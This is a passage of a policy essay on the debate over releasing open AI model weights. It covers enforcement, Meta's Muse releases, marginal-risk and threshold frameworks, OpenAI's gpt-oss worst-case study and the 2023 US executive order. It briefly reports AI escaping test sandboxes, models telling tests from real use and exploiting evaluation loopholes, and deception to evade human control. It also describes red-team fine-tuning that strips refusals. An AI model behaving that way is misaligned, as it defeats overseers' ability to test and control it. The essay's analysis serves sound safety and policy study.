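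The last step of this argument is too hasty, because fixing a weak point everywhere may take years, even if finding it takes only an afternoon, and an attacker needs only one unsecured printer. Anderljung and colleagues had considered rules for particular sectors, but thought such rules would probably leave some of the most serious risks uncovered. Howard fairly complained that they hadn't examined this further. But if securing the equipment takes time, that is also a reason to hold back a dangerous model until the equipment is secure.

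Liability has a similar gap. It deters companies well because they have money and reputations to lose, but it is much less likely to deter someone prepared to kill thousands of people, and the law can't act on a private deployment that nobody knows about. Howard's claim that developing a model can't be harmful has also become harder to defend. By August 2026, Axios was describing AI that broke out of sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test it. Rules that apply only to finished products would not cover such an accident.

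Howard also thought patience was reasonable because there was plenty of time. He cited two forecasters who put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 at less than 1%. Two years later, Meta told the public that superintelligence was in sight. Fast progress would weaken Howard's advice not to hurry, but it would strengthen his argument about power.

### Enforcement

Supporters of openness also argued that restrictions could not work without intrusive surveillance. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* points out that a criminal can ignore a licensing law. Governments might therefore require data centres to report customers who use a lot of computing power. But training gets cheaper as hardware and methods improve, so officials would have to watch more and more people.

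Suppose, for example, that developers needed half as much computation each year to reach the same ability. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ after five years:

10²⁶ ÷ 2⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is only about six times what Meta used for the largest LLaMA model in 2023. A rule meant for a handful of companies would by then cover many more.

Howard thought people could train models without data centres. The chips that train models also run computer games, and volunteers had already pooled their home computers for scientific projects such as Folding@Home. Yo Shavit, an AI policy expert who had designed ways to monitor AI chips, conceded that complete hardware-level enforcement would mean policing people's personal computers, which he called "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Howard replied that control would not work without such policing. He wrote that global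 surveillance and the bombing of unauthorized data centres were the only way to ensure the safety that Anderljung and colleagues wanted.

That is an exaggeration. Governments enforce plenty of useful laws imperfectly, and Howard admitted that organizing thousands of gamers to train a model would be difficult. More importantly, he was talking about controlling who can train or possess a model. A rule that only stops large companies from publishing weights is far easier to enforce, because these companies announce their models publicly and a regulator can fine them without looking inside anyone's computer.

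Such a rule can't remove copies once a thief has leaked the weights, and it doesn't bind developers in other countries. Supporters of restriction also can't dismiss occasional failures, since they argue that a single release of a dangerous model would be irreversible. The enforcement objection is therefore strong against any plan to keep a capability from everyone permanently, but much weaker against a plan to delay its spread.

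### Dissent among safety researchers

People who worked on AI safety were on both sides. When a research organization proposed licences for frontier AI, critics objected to its criteria in an online discussion. They included Quintin Pope, who studies alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The critics read the criteria as covering people who merely fine-tuned Llama 2. One wrote that nobody could enforce this without universal surveillance, and that trying would do more harm than good. Another pointed out that the rule would affect many thousands of developers, researchers and hobbyists. A more sympathetic participant thought the drafters had made an honest mistake and might correct it.

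That dispute was partly about bad drafting, which a higher threshold could fix, and partly about whether the people writing the rules knew who was using the models. Advocates who talked about a few frontier companies could, by choosing a threshold carelessly, end up regulating a large community of people with no connection to those companies.

The Mozilla letter divided colleagues as well. Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, a research group that trains and publishes open language models, signed it. So did Irina Rish and Blake Richards of Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio had founded. Their signatures show that they thought openness would help make AI safe, but not where, if anywhere, each of them would have restricted release.

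### Meta's change of practice

Meta was the most important company supporting open release. On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company had begun to see its AI systems improving themselves. He still wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence as broadly as possible, but he expected new safety problems and wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

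Meta's next model family, Muse, began closed. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from the open Llama models, although Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow. Meta cited safety concerns for not publishing Muse Spark's weights, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. Meta resumed publishing weights in August 2026, but only for some models.

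| Date in 2026 | Model | What Meta did with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Kept them closed |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion weights | Published them under a standard open-source licence |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder, its most advanced model | Kept them closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion weights | Published them under its own licence, with limits on commercial use |

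Zuckerberg announced the August release alongside a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He called a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. According to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, he also thought restricting the existing open-source ecosystem would be a mistake.

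Two months later, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said, "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models". He gave both safety and capabilities as reasons, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*. Wang also expected most of the world's AI to run on open models, and wanted them to be American. Only five weeks earlier, Zuckerberg had said on a podcast that it was "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them.

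Meta adopted a policy close to the one that Seger and colleagues recommended, which was to assess the risks first and hold back the most capable models. But by 2026 Meta also had more to lose from open release, because it had a model that it said had reached the frontier, and a company with such a model can make money by keeping it closed. Outsiders can't tell how much of the decision was about safety, so it is weak evidence that Meta had come to share the safety advocates' view or that open frontier models are dangerous.

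The decision weakens Meta's own argument about power. If it is dangerous for a few companies to keep the best AI to themselves, it is dangerous when Meta does it. According to Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Muse Spark Open was the strongest American open-weight model by some margin, but it was behind the best Chinese ones. Its release gave people a very useful tool, but not what Meta's own staff had.

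Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because the weights would be public, and tested it against its own framework for the most severe risks. Meta reported strong safeguards and said the model met the framework's thresholds for release. The same announcement recommended software for further tuning the model, a method someone could also use to try to remove the safeguards. Zuckerberg had promised in August that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them.

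## The conditional position based on marginal risk and capability thresholds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., February 2024) argued for judging open models one danger at a time, by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond what closed models, web searches and other existing tools already make possible. Many of the 25 researchers who wrote it worked at universities, but others worked at Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla's AI company. The group also included Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron, who had signed the Mozilla letter.

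Their advice to governments makes open release the default. They thought officials should consider stepping in once research had shown a significant marginal risk, for example by strengthening the systems that attackers target. They also warned against heavily burdening open developers without sufficient justification. Seger and colleagues had wanted developers to assess the risks before publishing, while Howard had wanted to regulate use and leave release alone. The marginal-risk position falls between these, since it allows limits on release but requires evidence for them.

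The NTIA, a US government agency, used the marginal risk test in its 2024 report on open weights, and in January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that people should evaluate the risks of openness this way. People who accepted the test could still disagree about the result, because they had to decide what to compare a model with and what to do when evidence was missing.

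### The six steps

Researchers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. If an open language model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, one researcher might be alarmed while another points out that the information is already on the internet. To make such disagreements easier to see, Kapoor and colleagues adapted threat modelling, a method from computer security. The method has six steps, and they applied it to cases including the use of AI to find flaws in software.

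| Step | What the analyst does | The case of software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Describes the misuse, the attackers and their resources | Lone hackers, small groups or state-backed attackers use a model to find flaws automatically |
| 2. Existing risk | Works out how serious the problem is without open models | Attackers have long had automated tools, and they need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them |
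| 3. Existing defences | Examines how society already protects itself | Defenders use layers of security, run the same tools to find flaws first, and pay outsiders who report them |
| 4. Marginal risk | Looks for evidence of what open models add | The researchers knew of no attackers who had succeeded with open models, and a closed service might not recognize an attacker |
| 5. New defences | Asks how easily people can deal with the added risk | Defenders can use language models too, and Google already used them to help explain what malicious software does |
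| 6. Uncertainty | States the assumptions behind the answer | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and better models don't upset the balance |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. They showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 a piece of code with a recently discovered flaw, and both models found the flaw. A closed service could in theory block such requests, but a programmer checking her own code would make the same request as a hacker. The conclusion applies only to the models of early 2024, so its assumptions would need to be checked again for each much stronger model.

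Kapoor and colleagues reached a different result for fake sexual images of real people, where they called the marginal risk considerable. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open image models let people without any expertise produce them and could be fine-tuned to depict a particular person. Users could easily get around the safeguards, and there were already several documented cases of harm. Because many image models already ran on an iPhone or a MacBook, the researchers recommended cracking down on the images and on models specially adapted to make them, rather than trying to stop the spread of the image models themselves.

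That case supports the framework, which helped identify a real danger and a practical response. The case also supports the advocates of restriction, because by the time the evidence was good, the models were on people's own devices and nobody could withdraw them.

Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Four gave no evidence of marginal risk. One of those, by Gopal and colleagues, clearly described the threat of an untrained person making a pandemic pathogen, but did not compare the model's help with what the person could find online. Another, Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks, didn't identify the attackers or say how common such attacks already were. The only complete study, by Thiel and colleagues, measured how common computer-generated images of child sexual abuse were on forums where abusers share material. It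 found that most came from the open image model Stable Diffusion and its variants.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that an incomplete study can still be right. Seger and colleagues were mainly worried about future models, and nobody can collect evidence of harm from a model that doesn't exist yet. The six steps work best for misuse that is already happening. For an ability that might appear in the next model, an analyst can complete the first three steps but has to guess at the fourth, which is to estimate the marginal risk.

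Kapoor and colleagues left AI takeover scenarios, which they called speculative, out of their framework, and they noted that it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. They also said the framework was not enough for deciding whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of release.

### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

A company needs a rule it can apply before it publishes a model. One option is a compute threshold, such as the 10²⁶ FLOP that Anderljung and colleagues suggested. Another is a capability threshold, which applies when tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability.

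Computation is a weak indicator of danger, though it is relatively easy to measure and a developer can estimate it before training starts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a model's capabilities are already an imperfect guide to risk, and that computation is one step further removed. A compute threshold can miss a dangerous small model whose developer used better data or methods, and it can cover a harmless large one. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), there is also no clear way to count FLOP for every type of system.

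The same paper put the frontier at about 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2025. A threshold ten times lower would have been the most cautious but could have burdened developers unnecessarily. A threshold ten times higher would have left out existing models, some of which might already have been dangerous.

The right compute threshold also changes over time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that to cover only the most advanced models, lawmakers have to raise the threshold as those models grow. To cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, they have to lower it, since developers need less and less computation to reach the same ability, so a single threshold can't serve both goals.

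Capability thresholds are closer to what people worry about, but testers can misjudge what a model can do. They may miss an ability because they didn't find the best way to bring it out, or because the model behaves differently during a test. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Testers can also overestimate the danger, because a model that answers questions about viruses better than most biologists may be little help to someone who can't obtain the materials or do the laboratory work.

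*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* therefore recommends using both computation and test results. Regulators can first filter models by computation, then use test results to help decide what a developer may do with the models selected. In principle, a company could skip these proxies and limit the risk itself, for example by setting a maximum yearly probability of a disaster that kills a given number of people. But nobody can estimate such probabilities reliably.

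AI companies have largely settled on one capability threshold for biology, according to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on AI safety. A model meets the threshold if it gives non-experts significant uplift, meaning it makes them better at a harmful task than some stated alternative would. Like marginal risk, uplift is a comparison, so a company that sets this kind of threshold still has to choose what to compare the model with.

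### Meta's framework

In February 2025, while it was still publishing its Llama models, Meta adopted rules under which it might have to hold one back. In version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta (2025) started from catastrophes it wanted to prevent and worked backwards to "threat scenarios", each essential to bringing one about. In one scenario, AI carries out every step of a break-in to a fully patched corporate network, for much less than criminals charge. In another, a small group with little or moderate skill carries out complex laboratory procedures for making a weapon.

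Meta then sorted models into three levels. It later changed the tests and the consequences in a second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| Level | Version 1.1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta can't reduce the risk: stop development | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one: continue only with sufficient safeguards |
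| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but doesn't enable it: do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario: deploy only with sufficient safeguards |
| Moderate | No significant uplift: release | No substantial contribution: deploy |

The critical level in version 1.1 was very hard to reach, because a model qualified only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies had equally dangerous models, each could say that the scenario would occur without its own. Meta could also move a model down from critical to high if it found that other barriers still stood in an attacker's way and added them to the framework as new scenarios. This is logical, because an attacker has to get past every barrier, but it let Meta change the threshold after a model had met it.

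The "high" level mattered more for open release. Meta planned to measure uplift by comparing people who had the new model with people who had textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. It admitted that testing could not measure uplift definitively, and left the final judgement to its senior decision-makers.

Another problem with version 1.1 was that it covered only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that nobody could bring about with existing tools, and Meta said it might remove outcomes that no longer met its criteria. If a competitor's model made some attack possible, that attack would no longer be net new, and Meta could in principle have stopped testing for it. Meta fixed this in the second version by using what people can do without access to general-purpose AI as the baseline.

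*Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how companies change their safety frameworks, records the change at the high risk level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The practical change is smaller than the new wording suggests, because version 1.1 already called for safeguards that would bring a high-risk model down to moderate, and version 2 allows deployment only once they have done so. For an open-weight model, the safeguards would also have to withstand users' attempts to remove them.

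### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI did a more direct test before publishing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in August 2025. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker would change. They therefore trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to stop refusing, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They did not publish the altered versions.

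According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The imagined attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not have trained such a model from scratch. In biology, OpenAI counts a model as High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, compared with what they could do without it.

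The researchers compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below High. In biology they also compared it with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The alterations brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero despite the model's safety training, but made less difference to what it could do. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web access.

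In cybersecurity, the altered model scored below o3 on every test. The researchers also used five simulated computer networks, where an attack requires many linked steps. None of the models completed an attack without hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss. OpenAI's internal safety group agreed that even the altered model did not reach the High capability threshold, and the findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

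The study was far more informative than a count of refusals. Some of its weaknesses make the conclusion safer. For example, the researchers did not give the other open models the same extra training, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But the conclusion is less certain because there was fairly little extra training data, most of the tests measured harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and some results were noisy. A better-prepared attacker might get more out of the model.

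Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticized the approach for its shifting, internal standards and lack of outside oversight. SecureBio ran some of the tests, but OpenAI set the standard and made the decision. Within weeks, according to Transformer, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

### Choosing a baseline

The gpt-oss study shows how much an estimate of marginal risk depends on what the model is compared with. The model added almost no risk compared with o3 and a little risk in biology compared with other open models. The study did not include a comparison with internet search, which would have required testing people with and without the model and could have shown a much larger increase.

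The comparison with o3 assumes that attackers can get around its safeguards. For the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, which the public could not access. If the safeguards on the public version stop most attackers, gpt-oss adds more risk than the comparison suggests. Kapoor and colleagues had warned against the opposite mistake of assuming that closed models are safe, since people can often get around their safeguards. The right baseline is what attackers can actually do with the closed model, which is hard to measure.

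*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates two baselines for measuring marginal risk. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper found that companies did not consistently say which baseline they used, and recommended that they state it clearly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with mature safety-critical industries, most of which estimate how likely and severe a harm is and check the result against fixed criteria.

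According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), by October 2025 at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to their competitors' models as a baseline: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI, for instance, might lower its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, but only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the competitor.

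Williams and colleagues thought marginal risk was generally a sensible measure, but not when the baseline is a competitor's model. A second dangerous model adds nothing to the risk of misuse only if attackers already know about the first, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. These conditions may well not hold. An attacker might know only the more famous model, or use one model for the part of a task that the other does badly. Accidents also increase with the number of users, regardless of what competitors release.

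European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but to ensure that each new system is at least as safe as the best available. A company that compares itself with its least careful competitor only has to be as safe as that competitor.

### How small increases add up

Suppose, as an illustration, that developers publish ten open models in a row, and each one raises an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the previous one. After ten releases, the chance has grown by a factor of

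1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6.

If ten successive releases each raise an attacker's chance of success by 10% relative to the previous model, a 1% chance becomes 2.6%. Developers who compare their models only with the previous one would each find just a 10% increase, so a rule that blocked releases adding 15% or more would allow all ten. Developers could also take smaller steps, since twenty releases that each added about 4.9% would have the same total effect.

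Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning about their own method, writing that developers should also consider absolute risk because a series of open releases could push capabilities to dangerous levels without any clear jump. Open weights make this worse because nobody can withdraw them, so the baseline for the next release never falls.

The newsletter post *marginal risk is bs* rejects the whole idea. It argues that a laboratory with a 1% monthly chance of causing a pandemic isn't excused because another laboratory is equally careless. In the discussion below the post, a reader offered a calculation that was meant to correct its arithmetic. Imagine three developers, each with an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, where the first to succeed has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. The risk of catastrophe is

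(1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 ≈ 89%.

With two developers, the risk would be (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9 ≈ 86%, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The reader was right that one more developer may make little difference, and the post's author accepted the correction. But the example also shows that marginal risk can look small because the total risk is already very high.

Courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines. Exposure at any two would have made him ill, so each company can truthfully say that he would have fallen ill even without the exposure at its mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all of them liable.

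Defenders of marginal risk reasonably reply that the problem with the arithmetic comes from moving the baseline. A developer that compared the tenth model with the world before the first would see the whole increase in risk. Kapoor and colleagues asked analysts, in steps two and three of their framework, to describe the risks and defences without any open models. Developers therefore can't use existing open models to justify releasing another. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the framework also allows comparisons with closed models, which keep improving too.

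Their second reply is that defences don't stand still. If defenders cut the attacker's chance by 10% after each of the ten releases, the result is

(1.1 × 0.9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.9,

so the attacker ends up slightly worse off than at the start. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that safeguards inside models get too much attention compared with those elsewhere, such as content moderation on social media and controls on the ingredients of weapons. This is a reasonable hope for spam and fraud, where defenders see thousands of attempts and can learn from them. It is a weaker one for an attack that has never happened, because nobody finds out whether the defences have kept up.

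Defenders also argue that absolute risk is too hard to measure. Williams and colleagues agreed that marginal risk is generally easier to measure, since catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about them. A developer can test whether one model beats another at a task but can't observe the yearly chance of a pandemic. Using a fixed pre-AI baseline keeps most of this advantage while making gradual increases in risk visible.

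### Who has to prove what

Much of the disagreement is about what should happen when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous.

| Position | Who has to show what | What happens if the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | The developer, that it can release the model safely | The developer holds the weights back or limits access |
| Howard | The authorities, that a person misused a model or deployed it unlawfully | The developer may publish |
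| Kapoor and colleagues | Those who want restrictions, that open release adds significant risk | The developer may publish, and governments fund more research |
| Meta and OpenAI | The company's own staff, that the model is below its threshold | The company's leaders decide |

The same gap in the evidence can therefore support opposite policies. Kapoor and colleagues found that four of seven studies contained no evidence of marginal risk, which gave them a reason not to restrict open models yet. Someone who thinks like Anderljung and colleagues could take the same finding as a reason not to publish the most powerful ones yet. The choice should depend on how bad a mistake would be. If a model might at worst produce more spam, developers can publish it and society can respond to problems later, but if it might help someone start a pandemic, waiting for evidence of harm means waiting until one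 has started.

Putting at least some of the burden on developers also makes practical sense, because only the developer has the weights before a release, and outsiders can't run a study like OpenAI's without the developer's cooperation. But a university or a small company could hardly afford to simulate an attacker with a million-dollar budget for every model it publishes.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. Models that outperform them would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. This would spare most small developers the expense. However, the best closed models keep improving, and a model well behind them may still be able to help someone build a weapon, so developers would also need a fixed capability threshold.

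## The 2023 executive order and the 2024 NTIA consultation

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which instructed federal agencies on AI. Safety advocates had spent the summer asking for licences, compulsory tests and limits on publishing powerful weights. The order made companies report on their largest models, but it required only a public consultation and a report on open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which ran the consultation, concluded in July 2024 that there was too little evidence to justify restrictions. It advised the government to keep checking whether that was still true.

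### What the order required

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of weights and works across a wide range of tasks. The model must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it performs very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception.

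A model that meets this definition still meets it after its developer adds safeguards. For example, a chat model that refuses to discuss nerve agents still counts if a little fine-tuning would get it to explain them well. This rule fits open-weight models because anyone who has the weights can do the fine-tuning.

The definition was hard to apply, though, because in 2023 there was no agreed test for a serious risk. The order therefore used compute thresholds for its reporting rules until the Secretary of Commerce could set other conditions.

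| What companies had to report | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations in training |
| A cluster of fast-linked computers in one data centre | A theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second |

A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would need

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

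or about 12 days, to train a model at the general threshold. The Llama models of 2023 were far below that threshold. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, at less than a fifth of the computation Meta had used for the largest LLaMA. Models can be good at such work without being big: NTIA's *Recommendations* later noted that some tools for biological design have only hundreds of millions of weights.

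Companies above the thresholds had to report their training plans, the security of their weights and their safety test results to the government, but they could still publish the weights.

Section 4.6 dealt with open weights but did not restrict them. It said that publishing the weights of a dual-use foundation model could greatly help innovation but also endanger security, for example because users can remove the model's safeguards. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult the public and report to the president. The consultation had to cover the risks of fine-tuning, the benefits for research (including safety research), and possible voluntary, regulatory and international measures.

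Section 4.4 directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to study how AI might help people make weapons of mass destruction, and to recommend ways of overseeing the "training, deployment, publication, or use" of risky models. It also required agencies that fund biological research to make their grant recipients buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a screening framework. Screening works equally well whether an attacker used an open model, a closed model or a textbook. Anderljung and colleagues had supported protections of this kind, as had Howard, who opposed the rules they proposed for AI developers.

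### Safety organizations' influence on the order

The order clearly resembles work that safety researchers had already published. Three months earlier, Anderljung and colleagues had suggested 10²⁶ FLOP as a first filter. Their examples of dangerous abilities included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and using deception to escape human control, and the order's definition contains both. These similarities show that the ideas were in circulation, but not who put them into the order.

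The order did not include the licensing system that Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had wanted, or the one that Bengio had proposed.

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, one fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Blumenthal, who had written to Meta about the LLaMA leak. Three other senators leading work on AI legislation each had a fellow too. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay for such staff, but many of Politico's sources called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term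 risks and away from rules that would constrain technology companies sooner.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy supports, runs one of these fellowship programmes. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy (2023), Horizon described its purpose differently, as bridging the gap between policy and new technology by training people with technical expertise and helping them find placements of one or two years. Both descriptions can be true, because an expert may be useful to a senator and also share the funder's priorities.

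In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI. She described several new groups, some of which wanted limits on advanced models, and said the Center for AI Safety had just registered its first federal lobbyist. Matsakis thought lawmakers also needed to hear from people outside this circle. Industry was already lobbying them. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro.

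#### RAND's part in the drafting

In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft the order. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, relied on that report in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz, Politico had found that RAND staff gave the White House substantial written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. He added that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott of RAND had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before Biden signed it.

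RAND disputed how much it had done. According to the same letter, a spokesperson said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. A spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. These accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because RAND's researchers could have written drafts without their chief executive, but "initial recommendations" suggests much less influence than "substantial drafts."

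Section 4 covers cloud computing, critical infrastructure, DNA screening and the labelling of AI-made images as well as open weights, so even if Politico was right about the section, RAND may not have written the part on open weights.

In his letter, Cruz presented the order as a plan to control speech and called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of Open Philanthropy's money actually came from Moskovitz and Tuna, although Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic. But some of the connections Cruz described are real. Matheny was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic, and RAND received $16 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI risk, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's letter. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) records a further $2.5 million to spend at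 Matheny's discretion, though that gift came too late to affect the order.

Later documents give more detail about people than about policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to show how Matheny, who worked in the White House in 2021 and 2022, recruited Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University research centre funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy. Buchanan replied that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The article mainly connects Buchanan to limits on chip exports to China, and acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them.

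Safety advocates therefore had unusually good access to the people writing AI policy. They may have strongly influenced the reporting rules. On open weights, their access led to a consultation that was also open to their opponents.

### The request for comment

NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) put about forty questions, in nine groups, to the public, including six on the risks of open weights and five on the benefits. The agency published it on 21 February 2024 and accepted replies until 27 March.

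NTIA asked several questions central to the dispute, including how long open models take to match closed ones and whether anyone can regain control of weights after release. It asked whether sites such as Hugging Face should host models that fail safety standards, and who should set those standards. It also asked whether 10²⁶ operations would remain a useful threshold, and what "widely available" should mean, since a developer might share weights with ten thousand organizations without posting them publicly.

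NTIA counted 332 comments, while the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives 362. The Initiative summarized 31 comments, nearly all favourable to open models. It promotes open source and chose those it found compelling, so its list can't show what most commenters thought.

The safety groups included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a Berkeley non-profit that works on the risk of losing control of AI smarter than people. It submitted a ten-page comment. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, summarized its recommendations in *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024). On the other side, the Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology think tank, compared limits on open models to past attempts to restrict encryption. New America's Open Technology Institute (2024) also wanted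 policies that would encourage open models.

| Who | What they asked for |
|---|---|
| MIRI | Developers should release weights only if they can be confident that this won't cause significant harm |
| Center for AI Policy | The government should get better at predicting highly capable AI, and keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available |
| The Future Society, which works on AI governance | The government should set risk categories and thresholds, with safeguards that depend on test results |
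| Stanford and Princeton researchers | Policy should depend on the marginal risk of open models compared with closed ones |
| Meta | There should be common scientific standards for risk assessments and tests |
| EleutherAI | The government should favour open models, because restrictions cost a lot and achieve little |
| Microsoft | Officials should consult open-source developers and adjust any measures that would hurt innovation |
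| Databricks, a data and AI company | Developers should be free to publish weights even at the frontier, with legal duties mainly on those who deploy models |
| Center for Data Innovation | The government should not restrict open models, and should defend them abroad |
| New America's Open Technology Institute | Agencies should work together to support open models as a counterweight to a few dominant closed ones |

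Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology drafted a letter, which the Open Source Initiative joined. OpenAI (2024), whose best models were closed, wrote that there were many paths to safe and beneficial AI, and that progress relied on innovation and free-market competition. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told NTIA to be wary of general claims about the risks of open models, especially from AI companies that wanted protection from competitors. That warning was reasonable for companies selling closed models, but it didn't apply to a non-profit like MIRI.

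#### MIRI's case for requiring confidence

MIRI thought AI might cause human extinction, but it wanted to set a precedent for future models and did not ask for an immediate ban. It wrote that current systems were probably not powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and that outside researchers' need for access was an important reason to make current models more open.

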